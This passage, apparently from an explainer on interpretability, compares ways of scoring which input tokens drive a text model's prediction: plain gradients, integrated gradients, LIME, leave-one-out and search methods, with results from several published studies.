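| L1 norm of the gradient | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Mean of the gradient | (0.3 − 0.4) / 2 | −0.05 |

The L2 norm of a token's gradient is the largest change in output, per unit of length, that a tiny shift in the token's embedding could cause. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token supports or opposes the prediction. The mean of the gradient's components can be close to zero even for an important token, because positive and negative components cancel.

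### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can miss an important word when the output has levelled off, which Bastings and colleagues call saturation. Suppose a review's log-odds of being positive rise steadily from 0 to 6 as we scale the vector of "great" from zero to its full length. At full length, the probability is 0.998 and changes at a rate of only 0.0025 per unit of log-odds. Gradient-times-input therefore scores "great" at 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015, even though setting the vector to zero would lower the probability by 0.50.

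Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability solves this case, because the log-odds are linear here. It does not help when the levelling-off happens inside the network, as with "great" and "wonderful", either of which is enough for a probability of 0.95. Suppose the two words' vectors are scaled to fractions *a* and *b* of their full lengths, and the probability is 0.50 + 0.45 × min(1, *a* + *b*). When both words are fully present, *a* + *b* is 2, so a small change in either vector has no effect. Both words therefore get a gradient score of 0, as they do with leave-one-out.

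Integrated gradients addresses saturation by starting from a baseline input *b*, moving all the token vectors towards the real input in *m* equal steps, and averaging the gradients along the way:

score of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σ *g*ᵢ at *b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)

The sum runs over *k* from 1 to *m*. In the first example, 5 steps give "great" a score of 0.35, 20 steps give 0.46 and 100 steps give 0.49, close to the true effect of 0.50. In the second example, the output rises with *a* for the first half of the path, then stays level. The average slope is 0.45 / 2, so each word scores 0.225.

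For "not" and "bad", which work only together, let the probability be 0.50 + 0.40 × *a* × *b*. The slope for each word then grows from 0 to 0.40 along the path and averages 0.20. With these formulas, gradient-times-input reproduces the leave-one-out scores, and integrated gradients reproduces the Shapley values:

| Words | Leave-one-out | Gradient-times-input | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
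|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great", "wonderful" | 0 each | 0 each | 0.225 each | 0.225 each |
| "not", "bad" | 0.40 each | 0.40 each | 0.20 each | 0.20 each |

The match is not guaranteed for other formulas, but with enough steps, the scores from integrated gradients always add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, is the same as the efficiency condition for Shapley values.

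Integrated gradients also depends on a replacement value, because its baseline stands for missing information. Bastings and colleagues tried the zero vector, the padding token and, depending on the model, the mask or unknown token. Hase and colleagues used the mask token because it had done well in their comparison of removal operators. A token identical to the baseline always scores 0, because *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is zero.

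### Vectors that no text can produce

Integrated gradients depends on the model's response to inputs that cannot occur in real text, such as a review with "not" at half strength. Suppose a second classifier gives a probability of 0.50 + 0.40 × *a*³ × *b*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of "not" and "bad". It agrees with the first classifier on all four real texts, where *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, so any method that only deletes words gives the same scores for both classifiers. Integrated gradients gives "not" and "bad" 0.20 each for the first classifier, but 0.30 and 0.10 for the second. Gradient-times-input gives them 1.20 and 0.40 for the second, although deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.40.

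The objection that gradient methods use inputs unlike real text also applies to removal methods. Some use zero vectors, which no text produces, and others use inputs that hardly any text resembles, such as reviews with half their words missing. Among gradient methods, the objection is strongest against integrated gradients. A plain gradient avoids the problem because we calculate it at the real text, but it describes only the model's behaviour very close to the real vector, where there may be no other word's vector.

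The path that integrated gradients follows may also cause practical problems in current models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the method's weak results in their tests to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever their meaning. They report that these tokens distort the gradients near the start of the path, where all the vectors are close to zero.

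### Computation

The plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. Hase and colleagues give run times for explaining 500 long texts with BERT, allowing about 1,000 passes per text for the slower methods. These work out as follows:

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.3 |
| LIME | 18 |
| Integrated gradients | 79 |

Integrated gradients was the slowest of the three because about half of its passes were backward passes. It may need fewer passes, since Bastings and colleagues found little benefit from using 1,000 steps instead of 100. With 100 steps, it would have taken about 16 seconds here.

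A backward pass can be faster than a forward pass. In one example with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Liu and colleagues needed 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass. They saved time by calculating gradients only for the token vectors, not the model's weights.

For generated text, which method needs less computation depends on whether we want to explain the response as a whole or each token in it. One backward pass is enough to score every prompt token's influence on the probability of the whole response, but separate scores for each of 500 response tokens take 500 backward passes. Removing the tokens of a 100-token prompt one at a time takes 101 forward passes, and each of these gives the probabilities of all 500 response tokens.

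### Early comparisons on classifiers

The comparisons from before 2025 used classifiers much smaller than today's language models and are mainly of historical interest. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested leave-one-out, LIME, sampled Shapley values and three kinds of gradient method. The tasks were e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. For each task, they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words.

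The study measured five properties of the scores and averaged them: faithfulness, agreement with words that people had marked, how well the scores predicted the model's confidence, whether similar internal activity led to similar scores across models, and whether it did so across texts. A gradient method came first in seven of the nine combinations of task and model, and LIME came first in the other two.

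This average is hard to interpret because it mixes plausibility with faithfulness. On film reviews with BERT, random scores averaged 0.517 and leave-one-out only 0.323. The faithfulness results alone are more useful. Atanasova and colleagues ran a deletion test with mask tokens, in steps of 10 percent. These are the areas under the curve of BERT's performance, where lower is better:

| Scores | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
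|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Gradient-times-input, mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Random | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

The L2 norm did well on the two collections of short texts. On film reviews, it was no better than random, and the results varied widely between models trained with different seeds. Gradient-times-input was among the best or worst methods, depending only on whether the researchers took the L2 norm or the mean of the products.

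Leave-one-out did surprisingly badly, barely beating random scores on the short texts, possibly because it replaced words with a baseline value of zero while the test replaced them with mask tokens. Pham and colleagues later found that removal methods do best when the test removes words the same way they do. The study did not include integrated gradients.

The gradient methods were also much faster. On film reviews with BERT, leave-one-out needed about 120 times as much computation as the plain gradient, LIME about 750 times and sampled Shapley values about 4,500 times. On the shorter e-SNLI texts, leave-one-out needed only 12 times as much.

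### Searching for sets of words

Hase and colleagues reached nearly the opposite ranking a year later. They scored explanations of BERT classifiers on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. LIME beat integrated gradients in all 20 comparisons, across five datasets, both measures, and models with and without counterfactual training.

Random search looks for good explanations directly by trying many random sets of words and keeping the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, but LIME won on comprehensiveness in 7 of 10.

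The paper's own method, parallel local search, improves the sets step by step. Suppose an explanation may keep five tokens. The search starts with ten random sets of five. For each set, it proposes a new one, usually by swapping one token in the set for one outside it, and runs the model on the result. It adopts the new set only if the test score improves, and it never tests the same set twice. Each of the ten searches gets 100 runs of the model, for a total of 1,000.

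Parallel local search had the best sufficiency in all 10 comparisons and the best comprehensiveness in 9. For short SST-2 texts, Hase and colleagues could try every possible set of words, and the highest comprehensiveness possible was 56.29. Parallel local search reached 56.28 and LIME reached 52.42.

These are the results for BoolQ, the collection of yes-or-no questions:

| Method | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
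|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| Random search | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| LIME | 2.15 | −1.56 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.78 | 9.05 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| Plain gradient, summed | 30.81 | 16.40 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

The comparison favours removal methods because LIME, the searches and the test itself all blocked attention to the removed words, while integrated gradients used mask tokens as its baseline. The searches also optimise the test score directly, as Zhou and Shah's search does, so their higher scores are weak evidence that their explanations are faithful.

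After counterfactual training, LIME's lead over integrated gradients shrank in all ten pairs of results. On SNLI, its lead in sufficiency fell from 23.8 points to 5.8. These drops give a rough idea of how much of the original lead may have come from the standard models' reactions to unfamiliar, altered text, which LIME measures and integrated gradients does not.

A search can also explain a model poorly even when it finds the best possible set. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The model counts all the digits, but a search for the smallest set that preserves its answer returns a single 8. Hase and colleagues blame the goal rather than the search, arguing that if someone could define what it means for a model to use a digit, one could search for that instead. This defence is fair, but it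 also means that a good sufficiency score cannot show that an explanation includes everything the model used.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

Bastings and colleagues planted clues in the training data so that they would know in advance which tokens a classifier relied on and could judge explanations without removing words. Such clues, or shortcuts, also occur in real data. For example, classifiers trained on film reviews have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest.

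The researchers added new tokens to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts, which made each dataset 20 percent larger. In the simplest shortcut, one token indicates label 0 and another indicates label 1. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determines the label. They planted each kind of shortcut in SST-2, longer film reviews and a collection of toxic comments, and trained BERT and an LSTM on all nine resulting datasets.

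To check that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts, they used test texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label. The classifiers labelled at least 99.7 percent of these correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50 percent. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top one or two, depending on the size of the shortcut. Averaged over the nine datasets, precision was:

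| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown token as baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, unknown token | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.76 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine datasets. For the LSTM, it scored close to 0.5 on all six datasets with two-token shortcuts, so it typically found only one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past that layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

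The choice of replacement mattered for both kinds of method. With BERT, integrated gradients did much better with the mask token as its baseline than with the zero vector. LIME had an average precision of 0.83 with the unknown token and 0.78 with the mask token. The researchers point out that the classifier had seen the unknown token, but not the mask token, during its training on the task. Hase and colleagues instead recommend the mask token, but they did not test the unknown token.

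The number of altered copies also mattered. When LIME used 100 copies with the unknown token instead of 1,000, its precision on toxic comments with a single planted token fell from 0.98 to 0.67 for BERT. Using 3,000 copies brought little further improvement.

These tests give stronger evidence about faithfulness than a deletion test, because their results do not depend on how the model reacts to missing words. But the planted tokens completely determine the label and have no meaning outside the experiment, so the results may not carry over to ordinary words that each contribute a little. Bastings and colleagues also trained only one model for each dataset and did not test leave-one-out.

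### Comparisons on generative models

Two newer studies use next-token models, and in both the researchers test methods of their own. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, add random noise to a token's vector instead of removing the token. They want the noise to be small enough to keep the input familiar to the model but large enough to reveal which tokens matter. The method has three steps:

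1. Draw a list of random numbers and, for each token, find the largest multiple of it that can be added to the token's vector without changing the model's predicted next token.
2. Take the smallest of these multiples.
3. Add that amount of noise to each token in turn and record how much the probability of the original prediction falls.

Suppose the next token is "basketball" and the prediction survives a multiple of 0.8 on "the" but only 0.1 on "LeBron". The method then uses 0.1 for both words. Each search takes 10 steps, and the researchers use 10 lists of random numbers. With a separate search for each list, a 100-token prompt would take about 11,000 runs, compared with 101 for leave-one-out.

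The Noiser paper compares its method with nine others on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In the first task, Known, the model completes a factual statement, such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". In the second, WikiBio, it continues a short text in the style of Wikipedia. The faithfulness scores below combine soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They are averaged over six models and use a logarithmic scale, where scoring words at random gets 0 and higher is better. The last column shows how often a larger Llama model could complete the Known prompts from only the top-scored half of the words.

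| Method | Faithfulness, Known | Faithfulness, WikiBio | Completed by the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.58 | 45 percent |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 3.67 | 51 percent |
| LIME | 0.44 | 1.54 | 39 percent |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.59 | 2.04 | 31 percent |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 1.78 | 20 percent |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.48 | 1.52 | 22 percent |

Gradient SHAP is related to Shapley values, but it is a gradient method, not a sampling method like KernelSHAP. The results on a third task, LongRA, are unreliable because eight of the ten methods have exactly the same scores for two Gemma models of different sizes.

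Noiser's large lead in faithfulness scores is weak evidence that it is more faithful, because Huang and Chan found that soft tests can keep more text for some methods than for others. The test also weakens token vectors, which is similar to what Noiser does to compute its scores.

The results for the older methods are more informative because the researchers developed none of them. Leave-one-out clearly beat the gradient methods on WikiBio but did about as well as them on Known. The ranking also depended on the model. On Known, leave-one-out scored 0.78 and gradient-times-input 0.59 for Llama-3 8B, but they scored 0.52 and 1.03 respectively for Gemma-2 9B.

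Leave-one-out did best in the completion test, and LIME also beat the gradient methods. But this test measures whether the selected words are informative to a different, larger model. That model could complete a prompt from "LeBron" and "sport" even if the original model had used other words, so Ghasemi Madani and colleagues rightly present it as a test of plausibility.

Liu and colleagues stay with gradients but question what to take the gradient of. A next-token model's last layer produces a vector *y* and converts it into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Their Jacobian Scopes choose a direction *v* for *y* and score each input token by how strongly a small change in its vector *x*ₜ can move *y* in that direction:

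score of token *t* = ‖*v*ᵀ ∂*y*/∂*x*ₜ‖₂

The Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen token, so it equals the L2 norm of that logit's gradient. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to *y* changes the whole set of probabilities the most. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of *y* itself, because lengthening *y* without changing its direction makes the prediction more confident. Each scope takes one backward pass.

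The last two do not require choosing a target token, which is useful when many continuations are acceptable. For example, when a Llama model translated a line of Dante, it spread its probability over several phrasings, and explaining only one would have left out the others.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and predicting the last word of an English translation from German. They replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The better of the Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly beat gradient-times-input and integrated gradients in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

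Many of the differences were small. For Llama-3.2 3B on story passages, the Fisher Scope scored 1.17, the Semantic Scope 1.16, gradient-times-input 1.12, integrated gradients 0.69 and random scores 0.23, where higher is better. The researchers picked the best of their three methods in each combination on the same passages they used for the significance tests, which slightly favours their methods. The comparison included no removal method, so it can't show whether gradients or removals work better in these models.

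### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study reduces a token's gradient to one number. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, the same gradients had a precision of 0.98 with the L2 norm and 0.42 with the mean. Hase and colleagues summed each gradient's components, which ranks tokens exactly as the mean does. The plain gradient's very poor result in their study is therefore little evidence about the L2 norm, which they did not test.

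Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. BERT's design gives a more specific reason to distrust the mean of a plain gradient. BERT adds the position vector to the word's vector and then normalises the sum, which includes subtracting the sum's mean from each of its numbers. Adding the same amount to every number in the word's vector therefore doesn't change the output. This means that the numbers in the gradient with respect to that vector add up to zero for every token, and their mean contains only rounding errors.

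In Atanasova and colleagues' results, however, the plain gradient did equally well whether its values were combined with the mean or the L2 norm. This would make sense if their software took absolute values before averaging, so that positive and negative values could not cancel.

The L2 norm is at a disadvantage in some tests because it ignores the sign. A method scores higher on comprehensiveness if it removes only the words that support the prediction. In a review with both praise and criticism, the L2 norm may rank both near the top, and removing them together could leave the model's confidence unchanged. Ignoring the sign is not a disadvantage in tests with planted shortcuts, because the planted tokens provide all the evidence for the label.

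Which method scores best can also depend on how the test removes words, even when the model and the explanations stay the same. When Liu and colleagues used zero vectors to test Gemma-3 4B on translation, integrated gradients scored 1.34 and the best of the three Scopes scored 1.20. When they used padding tokens instead, integrated gradients scored 0.42, below the Temperature Scope's 0.48.

The comparison also depends on the model, as the results for the LSTM and the Llama and Gemma models show. Harbecke and Alt found only low correlations between integrated gradients and marginalisation, and in Basu and Chakraborty's tests some gradient explanations did worse than random words. A good result for one gradient method on one model is therefore not a reason to trust gradient methods in general.

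Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label in BERT-style classifiers. Their evidence supports this use, but does not show that the L2 norm can replace leave-one-out for predicting the effect of removing a particular word.

### A limit of both approaches

Shapley values and integrated gradients both give scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for the real text and its output for an empty text or baseline. This total does not determine what the model would do with a slightly different text.

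Suppose two classifiers use only the number in "7 out of 10" to classify a review. Both give the review a 0.90 probability of being positive, or 0.50 if the number is missing. If the 7 becomes an 8, the first classifier raises the probability to 0.95. The second has learned to treat very high ratings as weaker evidence of a positive review, so it lowers the probability to 0.60.

With the missing number as the baseline, Shapley values and leave-one-out give the 7 a score of 0.40 for both classifiers. Integrated gradients does too, because the other words have no effect and the scores must add up to 0.90 − 0.50. None of these methods can show whether a higher rating would help or hurt, even with more samples or more steps along the path.

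A plain gradient measures the effect of smaller changes to the real input, but it can't reliably predict the effect of a higher rating either, because the vector for "8" may be far from the vector for "7". Someone who wants to know that effect can change the 7 to an 8 and run the classifier again.
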